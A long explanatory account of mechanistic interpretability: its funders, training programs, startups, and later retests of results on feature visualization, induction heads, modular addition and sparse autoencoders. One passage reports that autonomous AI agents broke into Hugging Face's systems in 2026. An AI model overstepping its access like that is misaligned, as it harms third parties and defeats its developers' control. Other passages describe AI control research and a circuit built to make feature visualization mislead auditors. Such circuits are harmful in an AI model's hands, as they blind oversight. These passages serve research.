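In October 2021, two months before Anthropic published its first paper on transformers, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, invited proposals for research on AI alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Academic, company and independent researchers could all apply for up to $1 million over two years. Olah wrote the description of the interpretability topic, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published for the organization as *Interpretability*.

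Olah wanted auditors to be able to catch safety problems that nobody had thought to test for. He asked for research that translates a network's weights into algorithms people can understand, and preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a loose account of the whole. The methods had to work on ordinary, widely used networks. They also had to be able to find unexpected algorithms, which ruled out methods that only test an algorithm someone has already proposed.

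Olah's long-term goal was to understand one modern network completely. He suggested three ways to tell whether someone had done so:

- The researcher can explain every neuron, taking the explanations of the previous layer as given, so that the account builds up layer by layer from the input.
- The researcher can explain every weight. For example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector in InceptionV1 have to be positive at the bottom of the patch, because that is where cars have wheels.
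- The researcher can write the weights by hand without looking at the original.

The curve circuit roughly met all three standards. With about 50,000 weights, it was the largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered. Olah estimated that researchers understood about 30 percent of InceptionV1's neurons, far more than in any other network.

He considered scale the main weakness of the approach and hoped that repeated structure would help. Grouping neurons that were rotated versions of one another had already simplified some early parts of image networks by a factor of up to 50. As a hypothetical example of a bigger success, he described finding that 0.1 percent of a language model handled social reasoning, so that an auditor could look there for attempts to mislead people.

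The first grants followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists a total of $14,459,002, which also covered topics such as human feedback and truthfulness. The organization did not say how much went to interpretability. The recipients included David Bau, who had led *Network Dissection*, and Ruth Fong, who had co-written *Net2Vec*. Open Philanthropy later raised the total to $15,700,072 and added Surya Ganguli of Stanford to the interpretability group.

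Larger grants to single groups followed. Bau's group at Northeastern University received $562,128 over two years for research on language models. Open Philanthropy announced in *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* a grant of $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger, who had developed the causal abstraction tests. Part of the money was for free course materials and a mentoring program.

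### Redwood, Conjecture, EleutherAI and Apollo

Several small organizations took up interpretability at about the same time. Redwood Research, whose staff had traced the indirect-object circuit, also developed causal scrubbing, a way to test a proposed explanation of how a model works. For example, if an attention head registers only whether the previous word is a name, its output after "Mary" should work just as well in a sentence where the previous word is "John". Redwood's researchers made such swaps throughout a model, exchanging all activations that should be equivalent under the explanation, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. A large drop meant that the explanation had left something out.

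Redwood then moved most of its effort to AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to undermine its developers. Former staff kept using Redwood's earlier methods. One mentor in MATS's *AI Interpretability* worked on causal scrubbing and automated circuit discovery, and now trains newcomers to look for signs that a network is planning.

Lee Sharkey proposed sparse autoencoders at Conjecture in 2022, helped found the London organization Apollo Research in 2023, and later joined the startup Goodfire.

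EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted to build an open alternative to GPT-3, contributed models to the field. In 2023 it released Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, with copies saved at 154 points during training. EleutherAI trained the models on the same text in the same order, so researchers could compare models of different sizes, or follow a circuit as it formed, without training models themselves. Google DeepMind used a Pythia model to study how language models recall athletes' sports, and Samuel Marks and his colleagues used the smallest one for their work on sparse feature circuits.

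### Why small models and free tools mattered

Anyone could download GPT-2 Small, whereas outsiders could not examine GPT-4's internals because OpenAI did not release its weights. Experiments on GPT-2 Small also took little compute. Patching each of its 144 attention heads at each of 15 token positions takes 2,160 short runs, which a single graphics processor can finish in minutes.

Software was a bigger obstacle. Under Olah's topic, a reader named Evan Murphy described trying to reproduce results from the Circuits thread. He had struggled to find the code notebooks because the articles linked to them through buttons that a text search did not pick up.

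Neel Nanda ran into the same lack of public tools when he left Anthropic, and wrote TransformerLens in 2022. The library loads dozens of open models into a common format. A researcher can then write a short function, called a hook, that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen activation and saves or replaces its value. Activation patching had previously required rewriting parts of a model's code. With TransformerLens it took a few lines, which worked on both GPT-2 and Pythia.

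Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game in which players wrote explanations for neurons. It later became a public catalogue for language models, as OpenAI Microscope had been for image networks. Its dictionary entries include those of Gemma Scope, and anyone can read the text that activates an entry without running a model.

The maintainers of these tools also moved into larger institutions. Joseph Bloom maintained TransformerLens for a time and wrote a widely used library for training sparse autoencoders. According to MATS, he now heads the model transparency team at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

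### Open problems and training programs

In December 2022, Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, graded by difficulty so that a newcomer with a laptop could pick one. To choose his students for the winter of 2023–24, he required applicants to spend about ten hours on an open problem of their own and show their progress.

MATS (the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program) pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, mostly in Berkeley. One winter, it accepted 63 of 429 applicants. Scholars received $4,800 a month, less than the previous cohort, and the savings funded about 18 more places.

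Nanda ran his own preliminary course for 30 people. For three weeks they watched him do research, attended his lectures, and read four papers: *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, *Interpretability in the Wild*, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. They then spent two weeks on a research project in pairs, and Nanda kept 10 of them. He therefore supervised almost a sixth of the whole cohort, and his students all began with these four papers.

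ARENA, a London program, taught the programming skills that came before this stage. Its free online exercises take students through building a transformer and using TransformerLens to find induction heads in it.

Interpretability soon took up a large part of MATS, although the program measured it in different ways:

| Cohort | Interpretability of all kinds | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
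| Summer 2023 | Not reported | About 20% of final projects |
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% of scholars' research, 52% of final presentations | 37% of final presentations |
| Summer 2024 (plan) | 35% of scholars' research | Not reported |

After the winter cohort, the organizers concluded that mechanistic interpretability was overrepresented and decided to take fewer mentors in that area and more in evaluations, control and oversight. They reasoned that a program with about 60 scholars could distort a field they estimated at about 500 technical researchers.

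MATS was growing, so its cut to interpretability was smaller than it looked. By MATS's count, about 90 scholars took part in summer 2024. If 35 percent of them worked on interpretability, that would be about 31 people, compared with about 28 the winter before. The program later supported 98 researchers with 57 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*.

Many graduates stayed in AI safety. In a MATS survey of the first four cohorts, 49 percent of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. But only 46 percent of alumni answered, and people who had left the field had less reason to reply.

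### Universities and workshops

Some of the university researchers, including Bau, were doing this kind of work before the term existed. In an interview with Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, he contrasted his work with that of neuroscientists, who may need five years to study a handful of neurons. He can record billions of signals from an artificial network in a few minutes, and the hard part is making sense of them.

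Universities can't easily run interpretability experiments on the largest open models. Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than one graphics processor can hold. David Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs such models on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop and sends it to the service, which runs it on the model and returns only the activations the researcher asked for. Students can therefore patch activations in a very large model without owning the hardware, although they still depend on companies to release the weights.

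Other groups formed around Geiger, Mor Geva at Tel Aviv University and Max Tegmark at MIT. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop gave them a regular place to meet. It began in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), moved to NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in 2025, and returned to ICML in 2026. By then its posters included work on linear probes.

### How many people work on it

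In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Seventeen were on its own team, which had hired 10 people in 2023. The estimate leaves out students and unsalaried researchers, who did much of the research on small models. Jobs still seem to have been scarce for people in training, since a single MATS cohort had about 28 scholars working on some kind of interpretability.

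The wider field of technical AI safety grew from roughly 300 full-time researchers in 2022 to roughly 600 in 2025. These figures are rough estimates based on staff pages, online profiles and guesswork, and they don't show whether interpretability grew faster or slower than the rest of the field.

### Goodfire and Transluce

Investors began to fund interpretability as a business in 2024. Goodfire, a San Francisco startup, raised $7 million that August. Its founders included Tom McGrath, who had worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind. It later hired Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI's Clarity team. In January 2025 the company released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models, and in April it raised another $50 million. Goodfire claimed in *Announcing Our $50M Series A* that its researchers had written three of the field's most-cited papers.

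In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The investors included the venture firm B Capital, Salesforce and Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive.

Goodfire planned two uses for the money it raised, according to its announcement in SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline gives the wrong sum. It would learn new science from models trained on scientific data, and it would retrain models by targeting particular parts of them. Goodfire said it had found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by the company Prima Mente, and called this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse engineering such a model. Eric Ho, the chief executive, compared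 AI to steam engines before thermodynamics. These are claims to investors, and medical studies are needed to show whether a biomarker is useful, however well anyone understands the model that suggested it.

Transluce, a nonprofit that started in 2024, builds open tools. One of its founders, Jacob Steinhardt, had co-written the papers on the indirect-object circuit and modular addition. Its first release included automatically written descriptions of all roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in a small Llama model. OpenAI had tried to do the same for GPT-2 XL a year earlier.

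### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had to work out why its models had done this. The Information reported in November, in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during this period. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

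The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized the report more fully in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. An OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or working with it in some other way. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers, and the two sides did not agree on a sale. These details come from unnamed sources. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, already owned a small stake in Goodfire from a $1 million investment in 2025, its first direct investment in another startup.

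On November 16, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would send assessors to work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will watch models' internal activations during training for unexpected behavior. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish results.

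Critics thought the evaluators would see too little. Altman had promised in September that they would have "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but agreed that the program fell short of Altman's promise.

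Goodfire hopes to sell software to the companies whose models it examines, and one of them has tried to buy it. This gives it a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass a customer, even if its researchers never do so. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, so they have less to gain from a sale.

### Gains and costs of growth

The clearest gain from the field's growth was that more people could check results. With shared models and tools, a researcher who doubted a circuit in GPT-2 Small could rerun the experiment within days, and outsiders later found faults in some of the early landmark results. Formal review also became more common. Sharkey and colleagues, who came from companies, nonprofits and universities in the United States, Israel and Australia, published their survey of open problems in September 2025 in a journal that makes its reviews public. Anthropic's early papers on transformers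 had not gone through this kind of review.

The new groups were less independent than their number suggests, because Open Philanthropy helped pay for Bau's group, Geiger's group and MATS. The MATS organizers said they could not have run the winter 2023–24 program without private donors, and singled out Tristan Hume, a co-author of Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*. Relying on so few funders can limit a field to the questions those funders find promising, even if it grows quickly.

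Many MATS scholars wanted to join the large companies, and those in the winter program ranked Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as their three most popular employers in a survey. One commenter, who worked on AI policy, asked whether the best use of such a program was to train staff for companies that could already attract talent. Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, replied that those companies' safety teams were good places to learn and that some research requires access to the most advanced models. He named Apollo and various university groups as the main alternatives for interpretability.

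Crowding was another concern. A reader of the MATS retrospective on the summer 2023 program worried that scholars were choosing projects with quick, legible results over speculative and neglected ones. The reply was that MATS mainly supported alignment research on existing kinds of AI systems, so the mix was to be expected. Free resources may have made the crowding worse. By early 2025 a newcomer could download Gemma Scope or Goodfire's autoencoders, browse their entries on Neuronpedia and get a first result within a week, while trying a different way of dividing up a network required building everything from scratch. That February, Nanda was still inviting applicants to work on sparse autoencoders, but he also listed models that reason at length and projects that tested the field's basic assumptions.

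## Later tests of the early landmark results

From 2020 onwards, several groups retested the field's best-known results more strictly. Detailed accounts of how one network does one thing mostly held up. Broader claims, such as that a mechanism explains a general ability, usually had to be narrowed. The tests largely contradicted the assumptions that finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it, and that a description matching a neuron's activations also explains its effects. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for claims that others can reproduce and try to disprove.

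### Generated images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured for the first time whether feature visualization helps people predict what a neuron does. Participants saw generated images that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and others that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. For comparison, they also did the task with photographs in place of the generated images.

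Borowski and colleagues had meant the photographs as a simple baseline, but people did better with them than with the generated images and answered almost four seconds faster. Experts did no better than other participants. The researchers defended testing generated images on photographs, which could seem unfair, by saying that the aim is to explain how networks process photographs.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had claimed that another advantage of generated images is that they isolate the cause of an activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a plain square. The square was placed where it reduced the neuron's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still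 activated the neuron strongly.

| Images shown as a guide | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 82% correct | About 67% correct |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

In the second test, always choosing the copy with the main object still visible would have scored 63 percent, so the generated images added little. But the squares were all the same size and may have been too crude to isolate some causes.

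*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) examined whether larger networks are easier to understand, as they might be because they have room to give more features their own neuron. It repeated the first kind of test on 767 neurons from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. Photographs helped people more than generated images for every network, and the newest designs scored worse than InceptionV1. People were right about 80 percent of the time with photographs, but their scores fell sharply when the two photographs they chose between produced less extreme activations.

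### How far a generated image can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's builder can make a neuron's generated images show anything at all. They started with one neuron, F, that responds to feathers, and another, D, that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. Three further neurons combine these, and k is a large constant:

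B = ReLU(D − k × E)

C = ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

"Don't Trust Your Eyes" (2023) describes a circuit that makes feature visualization misleading. One unit in the circuit responds to feathers in photographs and ignores donuts, yet feature visualization of that unit produces images of donuts. The circuit detects whether the input is a photograph. If it is, the circuit passes the unit the signal from a feather detector and blocks the signal from a donut detector. During feature visualization it does the reverse, so the method can raise the unit's activation only by drawing donuts. Using such circuits to make the visualizations for the whole last layer of InceptionV1 misleading lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

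Nobody expects an ordinary network to contain such a circuit, so the researchers also checked an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated images for the last layer's categories and compared the activations these caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, activations from photographs of a category were about as dissimilar to those from its generated images as to those from photographs of other categories. The similarity to the generated images rose only in the last third. This is good evidence that the network processes generated images differently from photographs. But the test covered only images generated for the last layer, whereas the Circuits researchers mostly studied neurons in the middle of the network.

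Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on any method that shows only a neuron's strongest and weakest inputs. If a neuron's activations range from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. Without strong assumptions about the neuron, no method that uses only the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, because two neurons can have the same extremes and behave quite differently in between.

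The researchers still recommend feature visualization for exploring a network, as long as other methods confirm what it suggests. The Circuits researchers had checked curve detectors this way, using photographs, drawn curves and the network's weights. Later methods have also improved the images. *VITAL* (2025) reports that, in a study with 58 participants, its images were easier to understand than those of other visualization methods.

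Later work supported the account of curve detectors and made it more complete. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that none of those neurons covered. One neuron that responded to two separate orientations split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. The feature for both weakened as Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, which suggests that it was partly a product of the method. Gorton presented these results as examples and did not test them systematically.

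### Induction heads and learning from examples

Olsson and colleagues had proposed that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, account for most in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which other researchers had discovered in 2023. When a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, function vector heads produce an output that represents the task.

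To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer taught the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. If the correct answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task.

One study examined 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. It replaced the outputs of 1 to 20 percent of each model's attention heads with averages and measured how often the model could still answer correctly after ten examples. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found.

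But function vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, so removing the strongest induction heads may also remove some function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test but left the top 2 percent of function vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious harm.

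Part of the disagreement came from the measurement. Olsson and colleagues had defined in-context learning as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had also noticed that removing most other heads raised the score. Damaging a model's ordinary prediction leaves more tokens that it can predict only by copying from earlier text, so a worse model can score higher on this measure. The original finding was therefore partly right about the quantity it measured, but it did not apply to learning a task from examples.

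Induction heads may still help models develop this ability. In the Pythia models, they appeared about 1,000 steps into a training run of 143,000 steps, while function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

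### A second algorithm for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues had shown that a small transformer adds numbers by placing them on a circle and adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the "clock" algorithm and found that a similar network used a different one. They trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59. In one version they fixed the attention weights, which made it hard for the network to multiply its inputs as the clock algorithm requires.

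This network instead averaged the two points on the circle. If w is the angle between neighboring numbers, then:

average of the points for a and b = cos(w(a − b)/2) × the point at angle w(a + b)/2

An ordinary clock face shows how this gives the sum. The pairs 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 8 + 10 all give 6, since 18 o'clock is 6 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9. Every other sum has its own line through the center, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices, hence the name.

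The weakness of this method is that opposite numbers cancel out. On the clock face, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both midpoints are at the center. The two algorithms therefore give different scores to a possible answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended on the distance between a and b. When the researchers kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the output scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. The network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, which cover some of one another's weak spots.

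The clock account of standard transformers held up, but small changes to a network's design could switch it abruptly between the clock and pizza algorithms. Some networks used both at once, and others used more complicated methods. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had not explained how the MLP's neurons turn the midpoint into the sum in the pizza algorithm. They had only checked that the MLP does this, by listing its output for every input.

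*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both algorithms are versions of a more general one. Each neuron is active only for certain sums, which are close together on that neuron's circle. In Nanda's network, for example, a neuron using the frequency 14 responds almost identically to 7 and 15, but its activity rules out numbers on the other side of its circle. Neurons with other frequencies rule out different numbers, leaving only the right answer.

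The Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory, is an exact version of this. If a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The researchers predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their measurements closely matched this prediction.

They compared the clock and pizza methods to two programs that run the same search procedure but store the data differently. This is a reasonable but loose sense of "the same algorithm", because someone predicting which sums are hardest for a network would still need to know which version it uses.

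### Circuit scores and misleading directions

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit kept 87 percent of GPT-2 Small's preference for the correct name. In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that faithfulness scores like this one depend heavily on the details of the ablation, such as whether researchers remove whole heads or single connections, and whether they replace an output with zero or with its average over other prompts.

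The choice of ablation changes what the circuit has to do. Averaging over similar sentences with different names preserves information about the kind of sentence, so the circuit only has to identify the name. Substituting zeros removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it too. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the ablation, and two scores are comparable only if the ablations match. This dependence on the ablation does not show that Wang and colleagues misdescribed the heads they found.

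Another problem arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that such a patch can change a model's output even if the model does not normally use that direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first differs between two prompts, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second affects the output but is always 0 on these prompts:

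1. The activations are (1, 0) on the first prompt and (−1, 0) on the second.
2. A researcher patches the direction (0.6, 0.8). Its value is 0.6 on the first prompt and −0.6 on the second.
3. To change the value from 0.6 to −0.6, the patch adds −1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.72, −0.96) to the first prompt's activations.
4. The result is (0.28, −0.96). The second neuron now has a value it never normally takes, and the output changes.

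The patch has switched on a normally inactive pathway, but the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model stores the difference between the prompts along this direction and uses it. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. Guided by the earlier circuit analysis, they also found a direction in the indirect-object task that passed their checks.

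Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it covered explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the examples found in practice came from the way Makelov's group had trained and tested its directions. They still thought the examples were useful to the field. It is still unclear how common the problem is, but the two-neuron case shows that it can occur.

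### Editing facts and describing neurons

Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to locate facts in the middle-layer MLPs of GPT models, then edited facts there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact helped with editing it. They found that edits could succeed in layers other than the ones tracing had identified, and that the tracing results did not show which MLP layer would be best to edit. The choice of layer mattered, but the layer's position predicted success better than the tracing results did.

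The editing method still worked, and it could work even in layers where tracing had not located the fact. Makelov and colleagues suggested that this is because an edit to one MLP, like their misleading patches, can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use for the fact.

Similar doubts applied to OpenAI's automated descriptions of neurons, which OpenAI had scored by how well they predicted activations. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. They checked whether a neuron was active on all the text that fitted its description and on no other text, and they intervened on the neuron to see whether it affected the model's use of the described concept. For example, if a neuron represents years, replacing its activation with one from a text about another year should affect what the model goes on to say about the date.

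Even the descriptions in which OpenAI had the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. OpenAI had warned that its scores did not measure effects on the output, and this test showed that the omission was important. A score based on predicted activations can also miss mistakes on text that the scorers did not sample.

### Universality across tasks and training runs

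*Zoom In* had speculated that different networks learn the same features and circuits. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda tested this on small networks that learned to combine elements of a group, such as two ways of shuffling a list. They proposed that the networks represent each element as a table of numbers and multiply the tables, much as the clock algorithm adds angles. The networks all seemed to use circuits from the same family, but the circuits they learned, and the order in which they learned them, varied between training runs.

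Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on the same task under identical conditions and reached a different explanation. They found that the networks relied on cosets, sets of related shuffles such as all those that move the first item to third place. A network that recognizes enough of these sets can find the one shuffle that belongs to all of them. The general account of modular addition was partly an attempt to reconcile these findings, because its sets of neighboring numbers are approximate cosets. Its researchers proved their results only for modular addition and conjectured that they extend to other groups.

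The dispute is a reason for caution about the evidence for circuits, because two groups studied the same kind of small network, could check every possible input, and still disagreed about its algorithm.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues directly tested universality in language models. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights, and measured how closely the activations of every pair of neurons matched over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. These neurons were usually easier to interpret than the rest.

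The finding rules out a strong form of universality for neurons, at least in these models. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had similarly failed to match single hidden units between copies of NETtalk in 1987. The finding is weaker evidence against universal features, because two networks that spread features over many neurons could learn the same features without having any neurons in common.

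## Evidence against sparse autoencoders and the retreat from them

Researchers judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations and how interpretable their features were. But an SAE can do well on both measures without finding the features the model actually uses, and nobody knows what those are. From late 2024, several groups looked for other tests.

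### Splitting and absorption

Anthropic had already observed that entries split in larger dictionaries. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this splitting in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries, using entries that respond to the first letter of a word. The researchers trained a probe to recognize the letter from the single most useful entry, then from the best two. Adding the second entry made little difference for N but greatly improved the probe's score for L, so the dictionary had divided "starts with L" between two entries.

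Splitting is a minor problem if a researcher can find all the parts and add them up. Absorption is worse. A dictionary may have one entry for "starts with L" and another for "lion", and the general entry may then fail to activate on "lion".

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" along the direction (1, 0) and "lion" along (0, 1). Its activations are then (1, 0) for "lake" and (1, 1) for "lion". A dictionary can handle "lion" in two ways:

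| Direction of the "lion" entry | Active entries on "lion" | Reconstruction | Sum of activations, which the penalty multiplies by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Both, at 1 each | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | "Lion" only, at 1.41 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty, so training pushes the autoencoder toward it. A researcher who reads the text that activates the general entry will see "lake" and "lamp" but none of the exceptions, and will reasonably conclude that the entry detects words starting with L. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

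### Two dictionaries from the same data

Conjecture's researchers had already checked whether different dictionaries contain the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI tested this again in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on the same MLP of a 160-million-weight Pythia model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

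An algorithm then paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize the pairs' total similarity, where identical directions scored 1 and perpendicular ones scored 0. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder weights or dictionary directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both comparisons.

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, and compared the dictionaries of features they learned. On a small model, two dictionaries shared only 42 percent of their entries. For dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. When they trained nine dictionaries on the smaller model, about 35 percent of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

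Shared entries were easier to describe on average, but some of the unshared ones were quite readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. Each training run's dictionary therefore lacked some interpretable entries that another run produced.

Autoencoders with the original ReLU and sparsity penalty overlapped more than those using the newer TopK rule, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that more than 90 percent of entries were shared. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

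Google DeepMind's team also said that it had started every Gemma Scope autoencoder from the same random seed. The shared seed may partly explain why another group succeeded in matching dictionary entries between neighboring layers of the Gemma models.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Anthropic had used a one-layer transformer with shuffled weights as a control, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues extended this test to larger models. They first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed it to the more cautious *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

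Researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, on copies of these models with random weights, and on a control in which every token received new random numbers each time it occurred. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, it read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

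In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower. Trained and random networks also often had similar reconstruction measures. Heap and colleagues suggested that a random network may preserve structure already in the text. Each word occurs rarely, and a random network still gives it a recognizable pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find an entry for it.

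The entries did differ between trained and random networks. In trained models, entries from later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, as abstract features should, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. The result shows that a high average readability score is weak evidence that autoencoders have learned something from training, not that they learn nothing from it.

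In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. In 2022, Conjecture's autoencoder had recovered nearly all the directions in its artificial data, so such results must depend heavily on how researchers build the data or train the autoencoder.

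### SAE features against ordinary probes

Researchers who cannot check a dictionary against the truth can still test whether it is useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probing, which has a simple and well-understood baseline. They collected 113 data sets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and ran the prompts through Gemma 2 9B.

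For the SAE probe, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the model's ordinary activations. They expected the SAE probes to do better when data were poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn noise.

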